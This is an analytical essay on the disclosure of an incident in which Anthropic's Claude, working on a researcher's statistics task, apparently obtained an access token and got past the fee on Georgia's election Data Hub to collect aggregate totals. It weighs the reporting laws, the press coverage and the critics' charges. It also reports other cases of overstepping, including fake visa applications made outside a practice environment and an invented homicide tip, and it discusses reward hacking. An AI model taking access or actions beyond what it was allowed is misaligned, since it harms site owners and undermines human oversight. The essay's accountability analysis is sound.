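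Claude's reputation made a misreading more likely. *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, an April 2026 analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, linked Anthropic's Claude Mythos to a heightened threat to elections because the model could reportedly find software flaws that the most experienced human experts would miss. The analysis was partly reassuring, as its title suggests, but a voter who remembered the warning and then heard that a model from the same company had been on Georgia's election website might well have assumed that the model had attacked the site.

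The reaction in late October supports some of this. Governor Brian Kemp said the episode was "on top of mind for everybody" and referred reporters to Raffensperger for details, according to 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp reassures Georgia voters after AI bot accesses public election data* (2026). He then talked about voting machines, which have no internet connection and which officials check in public and seal before an election. Claude had queried a public website for totals and had not accessed any voting machine, but within two days the discussion had turned to whether the machines were safe.

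Georgia also had a bad experience with a security announcement just before a vote, which Kemp made. In November 2018 he was both secretary of state and the Republican candidate for governor. Two days before the election, he opened an investigation into the state's Democratic Party over an alleged attempt to hack the registration system. According to a timeline in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he presented no evidence linking the party to any such attempt, and the party called the allegation "100 percent false". The allegation had grown out of a report of a possible weakness in a state web page, which a computing expert feared would let anybody obtain voters' registration information.

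The events of 2018 were not a good reason to avoid mentioning websites in election season, though an official who remembered them might have decided to. Kemp accused his rivals without evidence two days before the election. In 2026 the office had no culprit to find, because Anthropic had already admitted responsibility, and it had 26 days to answer questions.

Silence also wouldn't do much good unless it lasted until after the election, which was unlikely. People at Anthropic, in the White House and in the office knew about the access. Anthropic had written on 9 October that some of its cases involved state government websites, which gave reporters a reason to investigate, and two of the other agencies had spoken to the press within a day. If the story came out late, the office would face the misreading it feared closer to election day, and would also have to explain its silence. People who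 already distrust an election office tend to see a late discovery as concealment, even when the information withheld was trivial.

An early announcement would also have appeared alongside more serious news. On the evening of 9 October, the news was about fake visa applications and an invented tip about a homicide. A query for election totals would have been the mildest of these incidents, but by 25 October the story was about Georgia alone.

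Raffensperger's own views on trust support disclosing the incident. On 26 October he was promoting a record 20 risk-limiting audits, which would cover all 14 congressional races and six statewide ones. In these audits, officials check a sample of ballots to confirm that the reported winner won. "We built a system that people can verify," he told 95.5 WSB, calling audits "the way that you build trust". That is a good principle, but voters can't ask questions about an incident they haven't heard of.

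The office could have disclosed the access without a press conference, by posting a dated note on the Data Hub's page and briefing county election officials so they could answer voters' questions. Some reporters would still have written alarming headlines, but they would have had the office's account to quote from the start.

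## What disclosure rules applied and what deadlines they set

No binding rule set a deadline for telling Georgia's voters about Claude's access to election data. Several laws and policies set deadlines for reporting AI incidents or data breaches, but most concern reports to a government office, and the one law that requires notice to residents covers a different kind of event.

Duties to notify the affected agency, a regulator and the public are separate. Anthropic privately notified Georgia on 8 October and the White House on 9 October, which could satisfy a rule about agencies or regulators without informing the public. No court or regulator is known to have applied any of these rules to the Georgia case, so whether each one covers it is open to interpretation.

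### The task force's statement of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force made the strictest demand. In the statement that Curi and colleagues printed, the task force wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the notification and remediation process was "not optional". It told Anthropic it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

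The task force set no minimum level of harm, so the Georgia query would count as an incident on any ordinary reading. But its wording is weakest on informing voters. The sentence containing "must" doesn't say who should receive the disclosure, and the sentence that mentions the public is worded only as an expectation. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that the company had to notify the government and the affected agencies, and that the task force only hoped it would tell everyone else.

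The demand's legal force is doubtful. Officials told Curi and colleagues that they were "now mandating" notification, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But a White House task force cannot normally create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Congress can create one by passing a law, and a federal agency can do so under powers Congress has given it, usually after publishing a draft rule for comment. The task force cited no law and didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to report.

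Anthropic still had reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices and has often treated breaking a public promise as deceptive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which made it a bad time to defy four senior officials.

If the demand is taken at face value, Anthropic's record is mixed. It told Georgia the day before the statement, so it had already met the duty to the affected agency, though not if "immediately" runs from the discovery in late September. It published its report on 9 October but withheld the state's name for another 16 days. That was "full transparency" only if the public didn't need to know which agencies were involved, and the plain meaning of "full" suggests that it did. But no news report describes the task force objecting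 to the omission, and the task force named no agencies itself.

The task force addressed its demands to companies, so Georgia's secretary of state had no duty under them. Administration officials reportedly urged Georgia to go public sooner, but they probably could not have required it, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not simply order state officials to carry out its policies. Congress has wider powers over federal elections, but it has not used them to make election offices announce incidents like this one.

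### The memorandum behind the statement

To support its claim that companies had obligations, the task force cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies. It probably meant the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits the description and was ten days old at the time. President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord on 29 September.

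The accord does little to support the demand. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms as four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all and receive reports from everyone else. Nothing in this account requires a company to tell an affected organization, the government or the public about an incident, let alone by a certain date.

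One term relevant to Georgia commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which fairly describes what Claude did at the Data Hub. But if Anthropic discovered the query in late September, Claude almost certainly made it before the signing, so the access itself would not have broken the promise. The companies also agreed to fix the problems that their checks uncovered. Anthropic says it has blocked actions of this kind, which would satisfy that term even if no one informed voters.

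The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, likewise describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of later laws or regulations, which suggests they did not think the accord created any.

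Within ten days, the administration went from praising self-policing to calling notification compulsory, with no new law in between. A company could reasonably have been unsure what the rules were on 9 October.

### What federal officials added later in October

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period ends around 12 February 2027, more than three months after Georgia's election. According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

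Six days after the task force told companies to report incidents immediately, the officials put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. Anthropic had reported without one by contacting the White House, but a formal system might have specified what a company must report and how soon.

The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency, and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central term, "control incident", as a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator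 set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

It is unclear whether the definition covers the Georgia case. Nobody instructed Claude to request the token, but the definition concerns limits set by the operator, which was Anthropic, and the token and fee requirements were Georgia's. If Anthropic had a policy against obtaining credentials without permission, Claude compromised it and the definition could apply. If the researcher had just asked for public data and set no such limit, there was arguably no control for Claude to compromise. The query also has to count as "significant", and the statistics project was ordinary staff work, not training or evaluation. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. They fit the definition better because Anthropic had told the model to work in a practice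 environment and the model went outside it.

The agencies also defined near-misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one, and set up channels for companies to report both near-misses and control incidents. They asked companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and write a report afterwards. Following this advice in the Georgia case could have established the date of the query, which Anthropic has not published. But the agencies released the practices eight days after Anthropic notified Georgia, and the law does not require companies to follow them.

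### The California and New York laws

Of the two AI incident laws, only California's was in force at the time. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, almost certainly including Anthropic. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

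Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

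Nobody died or was injured because of the Georgia query. It also fell far short of a catastrophic risk, which requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That category covers theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, including theft "by false pretense". Someone determined to apply the law might compare that to obtaining data without paying the fee, but the fee for the election data was nowhere near $1 billion.

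The deception category doesn't apply either. Claude apparently got around a restriction on Georgia's website, but neither Anthropic nor the state has suggested that Claude deceived Anthropic. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report.

If it had, and if Anthropic discovered the query between 21 and 30 September, the 15 days would have run out between 6 and 15 October. The company would have had to tell California's emergency services office, but not Georgia's secretary of state or the public. California also exempts these reports from its public records law. The office is due to publish anonymized summaries of incidents each year, starting in 2027, but a Georgia voter could hardly have recognized the case from one.

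Hoefer points out that the risk of lawsuits helps explain this secrecy. A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details are as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so lawmakers who want frank reports have a reason to keep them confidential. Confidential reporting is a sensible way to learn about dangerous models, but it does little to inform voters.

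New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a much shorter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. But the act was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duty in the autumn of 2026. Before it became final, lawmakers also agreed to closely align its definitions with California's, and the Georgia query does not meet California's definitions.

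The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came closer to requiring disclosure. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is almost exactly what Anthropic's spokesperson said Claude had done. But a developer would have had to report such an incident only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. One could argue that a model taking access tokens without permission is evidence of such a risk, but a single query for election totals supports that argument only weakly.

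Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour limit if one had applied. Counted from the same range of discovery dates, the limit would have expired between 24 September and 3 October, at least five days before Anthropic contacted Georgia.

### Georgia's data-breach law

Georgia's breach law, the Georgia Personal Identity Protection Act, comes closest to a duty to tell voters. Unlike the AI laws, it requires notice to the people affected. It covers companies that sell personal information and "data collectors", a term that includes state and local agencies. It exempts agencies that keep records primarily for traffic safety, law enforcement or licensing. The secretary of state's office could claim this exemption because it licenses many professions, but the argument would be weak because the office also keeps the state's voter rolls.

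Georgia law requires an agency to notify state residents when an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the agency reasonably believes this has happened. The agency must notify them "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The law sets no specific number of days, and it allows time for police investigations and for working out what happened. It does not require a report to the state's attorney general.

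The duty to notify depends on whether personal information was taken, which the law defines as a person's name together with details such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or bank account number. Those details also count without the name if they would be enough to steal someone's identity. Anthropic's spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that Claude obtained no individual voter records. If that is correct, there was no breach as the law defines it, and no duty to notify anyone.

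Even if an AI model had downloaded a whole voter list without paying, that might not have triggered the law, because the lists Georgia sells leave out Social Security and driver's license numbers. The law also excludes information that government records lawfully make available to the general public. Georgia officials stressed to Compton and other reporters that the data was public, but they hardly need that argument under this law, because totals are not personal information.

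In 2015, the secretary of state's office, then under Brian Kemp, sent political parties and news organizations discs containing the Social Security numbers and other private details of more than six million voters. The recipients were entitled only to the ordinary voter list. The public learned of the release the following month, from a lawsuit accusing the office of failing to notify voters. The breach law covers such a release, so that lawsuit had an obvious basis that a lawsuit over the Data Hub would lack.

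The law also puts the main duty on the organization that holds the data, assuming it will find out about a breach, but in the Georgia case only Anthropic knew. The law firm Lowenstein noticed the same pattern in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Georgia has a 24-hour deadline for businesses that discover a breach, but it covers only those that maintain the data on an agency's behalf. Anthropic had only visited the website. Lowenstein suggests that organizations write notice requirements into their contracts with AI companies and their suppliers, but that would not help an election office whose website any AI agent can visit without a contract.

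A separate Georgia law, passed in 2021, requires state agencies to report serious cyber attacks and data breaches to the state's emergency management director. The law is aimed at events that endanger lives, disrupt services or substantially affect the security of systems, so it probably did not apply either. Those reports are confidential too.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers follow a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner privately and publishes the details once the owner has fixed it or a set period has run out. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives owners 90 days. No law enforces this custom in this case.

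Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it withheld the agencies' names. The Georgia disclosure was early by this standard. Forty-five days from 8 October is 22 November, and 90 days is 6 January 2027, so a researcher who had found a real flaw in the Data Hub could have waited until well after the election to disclose it without breaking the custom.

But the comparison is imperfect. The waiting period exists to give the owner time to make repairs, and Georgia's office saw nothing to repair. The custom is also meant for cases where the finder discovers a weakness before anyone misuses it, whereas Anthropic was reporting what its own model had already done, which is closer to admitting an incident than to reporting a flaw.

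The custom also does not require secrecy about whose system is affected. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces which company received a report and which product is affected within about a week of reporting the flaw, but withholds the technical details. It evidently does not think that naming the owner gives away the flaw. The same approach in Georgia would have meant naming the secretary of state's office and the Data Hub by about 15 October, ten days before the first news stories did so. Anthropic says the organizations asked it not to name them, and a researcher might well respect such a request.

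### The Georgia dates under each standard

The dates in the table assume that Anthropic discovered the query between 21 and 30 September. For standards that did not apply, they show when the deadline would have fallen.

| Standard | Who tells whom | Time allowed | Date for Georgia | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Company staff and auditors tell a board committee | None given | None | Anthropic signed it, but it has no known duty to tell outsiders |
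| Task force statement, 9 October | AI companies tell affected entities and the public | "Immediate" | 9 October | Yes by its wording, but probably not legally binding |
| Federal incident practices, 16 October | Developers tell NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA | Voluntary | None | Doubtful, and published too late |
| California's SB 53 | Developers tell the state's emergency services office | 15 days from discovery | 6 to 15 October | Almost certainly not |
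| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers tell the state | 72 hours | 24 September to 3 October | No, not yet in force |
| Georgia's breach law | State agencies tell affected residents | "Without unreasonable delay" | No fixed date | No, if Claude took only totals |
| Vulnerability disclosure | The finder tells the owner, then the public | Usually 45 or 90 days before publication | 22 November or 6 January | Only as a comparison |

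Anthropic notified Georgia 8 to 17 days after it probably discovered the access. That is later than New York's 72-hour deadline and between a week before and two days after California's 15-day deadline. Neither state requires notice to the affected organization, so these deadlines only indicate what lawmakers consider prompt. Anthropic's conduct in July may be a better guide. According to Lowenstein, it told the organizations whose systems Claude had broken into within days of starting its review, and it published its account nine days after the event that prompted the review. Those incidents were far more serious, which partly explains the speed, but they were also harder to investigate than one query to a public website.

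The fixed reporting deadlines also don't count the time before discovery. Hoefer dates the false homicide tip in Philadelphia to July, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. A company could take two months to detect an incident and still meet a 72-hour deadline. The same would be true in Georgia, where the query may have been weeks or months old when Anthropic found it.

The task force's demand is the only standard that sets a date before the election for disclosure to the public, and no court is likely to enforce it. Georgia's open records law generally gives an agency three business days to produce requested records or say when it will. But that period starts only when a request arrives, and before 25 October few people outside government had any reason to send one.

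## What the critics said and whether their charges hold

No law required anyone to tell Georgia's voters about the access before 25 October, so criticism of the delay depends on what voters could reasonably expect. Few of the people quoted in the first three days of coverage criticized the delay. Most of the anger was about what Claude had done, and most coverage of the delay repeated one Axios report.

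### Who criticized the delay

The plainest complaint appeared on Townhall, a conservative news site, on 27 October. The headline of Charles (2026), *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data*, ended with "Nobody Told Voters for Weeks", and the site's one-line summary described disclosure as "delayed before midterms". Neither line blames anyone in particular. "Nobody" covers Anthropic, the secretary of state's office and the White House, all of which knew about the access by 9 October.

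Curi and Isenstadt had been more specific two days earlier, when they wrote that it was now "Georgia's turn" to face criticism over disclosure. This was their own observation, and they quoted no official who criticized the state. The public reaction over the next day hardly supported it, because most of it was aimed at Anthropic.

Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026) collected that reaction from social media on 26 October. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of Homeland Security, wrote that "if done by a human, this would be a federal crime". Shermichael Singleton, a Republican strategist, asked what was going on at Anthropic. An anonymous account that posts as a law professor wanted a criminal investigation of whoever had allowed it. The journalist Mehdi Hasan and Alyssa Farah Griffin, a former communications director in Trump's White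 House, expressed little more than exasperation. These people disagree about much of American politics, but they were all reacting to the access, and none of the quoted posts mentioned the delay.

Holly Elmore, who leads the AI safety group PauseAI US, objected to how people described the episode. "Actually Dario Amodei and the staff of Anthropic did this," she wrote. Her objection usefully corrects the word "rogue", which Charles and Raw Story both put in their headlines, as did Moran (2026) in *‘Reward hacking’*, a Daily Caller News Foundation story that WorldNetDaily carried. Claude was working on a task from an Anthropic researcher, with access that Anthropic had provided. "Reward hacking" is also a doubtful label. It usually means that a model earns credit in training by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. A statistics project for a colleague has no score to exploit, although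 a habit from training could carry over.

Kayyem's remark matters for the delay because officials who kept quiet about a possible federal crime would have much more to explain. But it is far from clear that she is right. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access to a computer without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court said this depends on whether the gates are up or down for a particular user. Access seems open if a website gives a token to anyone who asks, but closed if it reserves the token for paying customers. It is still unclear which kind of token Georgia used. The state, which would be the victim, also insists that nothing unlawful happened.

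Several outlets covered the delay by repeating Axios's account, in which Georgia ignored federal requests to go public sooner. EconoTimes credited Axios in its headline, *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, in India's Free Press Journal, repeated that federal officials had urged Georgia to speak but left out the claim that Georgia ignored them. Raw Story and Tech Times UK also relayed the account. It still depends on one unnamed person, though its appearance in five outlets, including Axios, might make it seem well established.

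Reporters asked Governor Brian Kemp about Claude, but 95.5 WSB quoted no complaint from him about the timing of the disclosure. Kemp ran the secretary of state's office for eight years, so he may have sympathized with it.

### How accurate the headlines were

Anthropic says Claude took aggregate counts, but several headlines could easily have left the impression that it took people's personal records, which would make the delay sound worse. Georgia sells lists of its voters by name, so "voter data" naturally suggests names and addresses.

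| Source | Words for the data in the headline | Headline says the data was public? | Headline says it was counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi and Isenstadt | "Georgia voter data" | No | No |
| Raw Story | "voter data" | No | No |
| Scripps News | "voter data" | No | No |
| Compton | "publicly available Georgia voter data" | Yes | No |
| WSB-TV | "public voter data" | Yes | No |
| Moran | "public voter info" | Yes | No |
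| Wickert and Groves | "Georgia voting data" | No | No |
| Charles | "Georgia's Election Data" | No | No |
| Kanchwala | "Georgia Vote-Count Data" | No | Yes |

Six of the nine headlines refer to "voter" data or information, and only Kanchwala's makes clear that the data consisted of counts. Its wording may still be slightly inaccurate, because the counts were more likely of voters than of votes. An earlier EconoTimes headline, with the phrase "Aggregate Counts", was better than any of these.

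The articles were generally more careful than their headlines. Curi and Isenstadt wrote "aggregate vote counts" in the body of their story, and so did Raw Story in its second paragraph, below a headline in which Claude "smashes through" a paywall. Scripps News added to its headline that officials saw no foul play. Townhall, however, listed "Voter Data Breach" among the keywords for Charles's article. If Claude took only totals, that label is wrong under the definition in Georgia's breach law.

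Reporters had some excuse, because Georgia's officials use the same loose vocabulary. In April, *Secretary Raffensperger Unveils New Voter Data Tool to Enhance Election Transparency* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) announced a Data Hub upgrade that let people look up turnout by party, so the office itself had applied the term "voter data" to turnout totals. On 26 October its spokesperson, Robert Sinners, told Wickert and Groves that Claude had accessed "publicly available voter information". Still, reporters could have written "election totals", which is just as short and much clearer.

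### The weeks in which voters did not know

Charles's central claim is correct, since the public learned of the access 17 days after the state's office did.

Anthropic's 9 October report can't count as telling Georgia's voters, because it mentioned neither Georgia nor elections, even though Anthropic could argue that publishing it told everyone.

Many voters had already cast their ballots by the time they found out. 720 The Voice's *AI Bot Bypasses Georgia Election Data Paywall* (2026), a Georgia radio station's summary of other outlets' reports, put the number of early ballots cast by then at more than one million, over a third of the eventual total of 2.8 million. The station credited the figure to Axios, but the version of the Axios story from 6:28 pm on 25 October doesn't include it, so it may come from a later update or another source. The figure is still plausible for that stage of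 early voting.

The number of weeks also depends on the starting point. If Claude made the query in June, Georgians went about four months without knowing. Anthropic probably didn't know either for most of that time. Critics can't fairly accuse it of withholding something it hadn't noticed, although its failure to notice is a separate fault.

### Whether Anthropic concealed the incident

Concealing something means trying to stop people from finding out, and Anthropic made discovery more likely by telling the state, briefing the White House and publishing a report that appears to describe the case. A company with something to hide would have been unlikely to brief the White House, because the administration had already faulted Anthropic over disclosure and had good reason to use the information against it.

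The report also contained worse stories than the query for totals. The invented homicide tip was far more damaging, and if Anthropic had wanted to hide embarrassing news, it would have hidden that first.

The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic withheld the name for 16 days, during which early voting opened. It also described the whole group of cases as having minimal impact, which gave reporters little reason to look further. Its planned share sale gave it a commercial motive for keeping its own name out of election news. None of this shows that the motive affected the decision. Anthropic left out the names of all the organizations and had given a reason that applied to all of them.

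The early private notice deserves only limited credit. It let the state's office check its website and make an announcement, but it helped voters only if the office acted on it. The public report described how Claude had behaved but did not help the residents of any particular state, so even together the two disclosures left out the people whose election office was involved.

On this evidence the charge of concealment fails, though critics can fairly complain that Anthropic's disclosure was too vague to help Georgians. That judgment could change depending on whether Georgia asked for anonymity and how Anthropic answered, or would have answered, a reporter's question about Georgia before 25 October. A false denial would have been concealment, but nothing in the coverage suggests that Anthropic gave one.

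### Whether Georgia concealed it

This charge is stronger against the secretary of state's office, because it made no public statement until reporters were working on the story. It also knew which state was involved and needed nobody's permission to say so.

Nothing in the coverage shows that the office lied about the incident or refused to answer questions about it. Its deputy secretary confirmed the access on the record, in time for WSB-TV to publish before Axios did. The office also gave WSB-TV the dates of both private notices. Those dates are the best evidence of the delay, and the office probably would not have supplied them if it were determined to hide the delay.

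The early confirmation is less impressive because a coming national story may have prompted it. Curi and Isenstadt attributed part of their account to Georgia officials, so they had probably contacted the office before they published.

The silence is also harder to excuse as routine because the office had issued a press release in April when it improved the Data Hub. It evidently thought the public cared about the site, and it had a ready way to reach people but chose not to use it in October.

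A detail about the access token may also count against the office. According to 720 The Voice, which credited The Guardian, Claude found the instructions for getting a token on an outdated state website. If this describes Georgia, an old government page contained instructions for getting data that the state normally charges for. The office would then have had a page to take down or correct, and a legitimate reason to wait a few days before drawing attention to it. No official has given that reason. Sinners said there was no need to change the office's "public facing website", which could be true of the Data Hub even if an older page needed to be changed.

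The evidence shows that Georgia withheld the news, which is not quite the same as concealing it. An office can fail to announce something because nobody there thinks it important. But if Axios's source is right, federal officials had told the office they thought the news was important and it still said nothing, which would be much closer to concealment. The office's reply to those requests, if they were made, would probably show whether it concealed the news.

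### How much the approaching election mattered

A Georgian who had heard about Claude's access on 10 October could have done very little to protect a ballot, because nothing threatened it. Andy Green, the cybersecurity professor who looked at the Data Hub, told WSB-TV that no one's vote had been altered. People whose Social Security numbers are stolen can freeze their credit, but there is no equivalent precaution against someone else's AI model looking up totals.

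The information had some civic use, though. Voters could have asked Raffensperger's office what had happened, and asked the candidates for governor and the US Senate what they would do about AI agents that act without permission. People who had already voted could still ask, but could no longer use the answers in deciding how to vote. That was the real harm of the delay for more than a million people, but for most of them it was small, because few would have changed their vote over the information.

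The risk of a false alarm is more serious. Officials could have named Georgia around 10 October, a little over three weeks before the election, or waited until the votes were in. Instead, the name came out nine days before election day. Georgia's recent history suggests that alarms take time to resolve. In March 2017 the FBI began investigating after someone may have compromised as many as 7.5 million voter records at Kennesaw State's election center. According to a timeline in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the university didn't say until 31 March, four weeks later, that investigators had traced the breach to a "security researcher". The Claude case should have been much quicker to explain, because Anthropic had identified itself from the start, but nine days still left little time to do so.

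The 2018 hacking allegation, which Kemp's office made two days before the vote, is a worse precedent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later found that state investigators' files did not support it, but by then Kemp had narrowly won the governorship. Sara Tindall Ghazal, who ran the state Democratic Party's voter protection work and had helped alert the authorities to weaknesses in the election website, called the accusation "a breach of public trust". The news about Claude was true, but the 2018 case shows how much harm a misleading story can do when it comes out too late for anyone to correct it.

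Early naming seems the safest of the three options, although it would have given people three weeks to spread a false version of the story when, as Raw Story noted, federal officials were already warning election offices about AI-powered threats. The office would have had time to answer questions, and the unremarkable facts about aggregate counts would have been familiar by election day. Waiting until after the election would have avoided frightening anyone away from the polls, but the story would then have come out during the counting and audits, when losing candidates have the strongest reason to look for something suspicious.

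There is little sign that the late news did much damage. Early turnout was heading for a record when the story broke and ended as a record for a midterm. That is weak evidence, because turnout might have been even higher without the story, and people who lose trust in an election may still vote in it. But the critics are right that the timing made the delay worse, because the delay used up most of the time officials had to explain a harmless event calmly.

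### Whether the incident was too minor to announce

The opposite complaint is that the episode didn't deserve an announcement. The Data Hub upgrade in April supports this view. If Claude collected turnout figures, as 95.5 WSB reported, they may have been very close to the data the office had been inviting Georgians to look up since then. A state can't sensibly treat every such lookup as a security incident.

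Yet the office had recently learned that a Princeton researcher named Springer had used public election data to match voters with their ballots, according to AJC (2026). In response, the office sent a memo that summer telling local election officials to remove some of the data. Gabriel Sterling, a senior official there, said that the matching still involved a fair amount of guessing and that the new instructions should make it impossible. Springer warned that AI language models were making this kind of work possible for people who couldn't program.

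Springer's method appears to have needed much more detailed data than the totals Claude took, so it doesn't show that Claude did any harm, but it does weaken the argument that public data must be harmless. Within a few months, the same office had pulled some public election records because of what people could do with them, and had then dismissed an AI model's access because the records were public. Both decisions may have been right, but the office should have justified the second one better, for example by describing the exact figures Claude had obtained.

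The argument that the access was harmless is also mainly about the data, while most of the critics were worried about the behavior. Kanchwala described Georgia as the first case that anyone had publicly tied to a named state's election data, which makes it informative even if the totals were worthless. Other states run similar websites, and their officials could have checked them for old token instructions before the election if they had known what kind of site was involved. Anthropic said it notified the agencies in its own cases, but that doesn't help other agencies whose websites a model might visit next.

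The people who call the incident minor are right about the harm, which is a good reason to keep the notice short and undramatic, but not a good reason to withhold it.

### What changed after the story broke

By 27 October, officials and reporters had described only small consequences. Anthropic said it had already put blocks in place, and the state said it would not change its website. State officials also told 95.5 WSB, without committing to much, that they were continuing to monitor cybersecurity concerns.

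FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026) refers to a "cybersecurity review" that the access had triggered. This was probably the investigation that Raffensperger's office had already carried out, not a new inquiry. The call for a criminal investigation came from an anonymous social media account, and the early coverage doesn't report that any prosecutor took it up.

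In a story that also covered Claude, Raffensperger told 95.5 WSB, "We're going to beat this thing to death with audits." He was talking about trust in the results generally, not responding to the critics, and ballot audits couldn't reveal anything about a query to a website. They would still be the best answer to a losing candidate who cited Claude as a reason to doubt the count, because they test the count directly and don't depend on anyone's assurances about the Data Hub.
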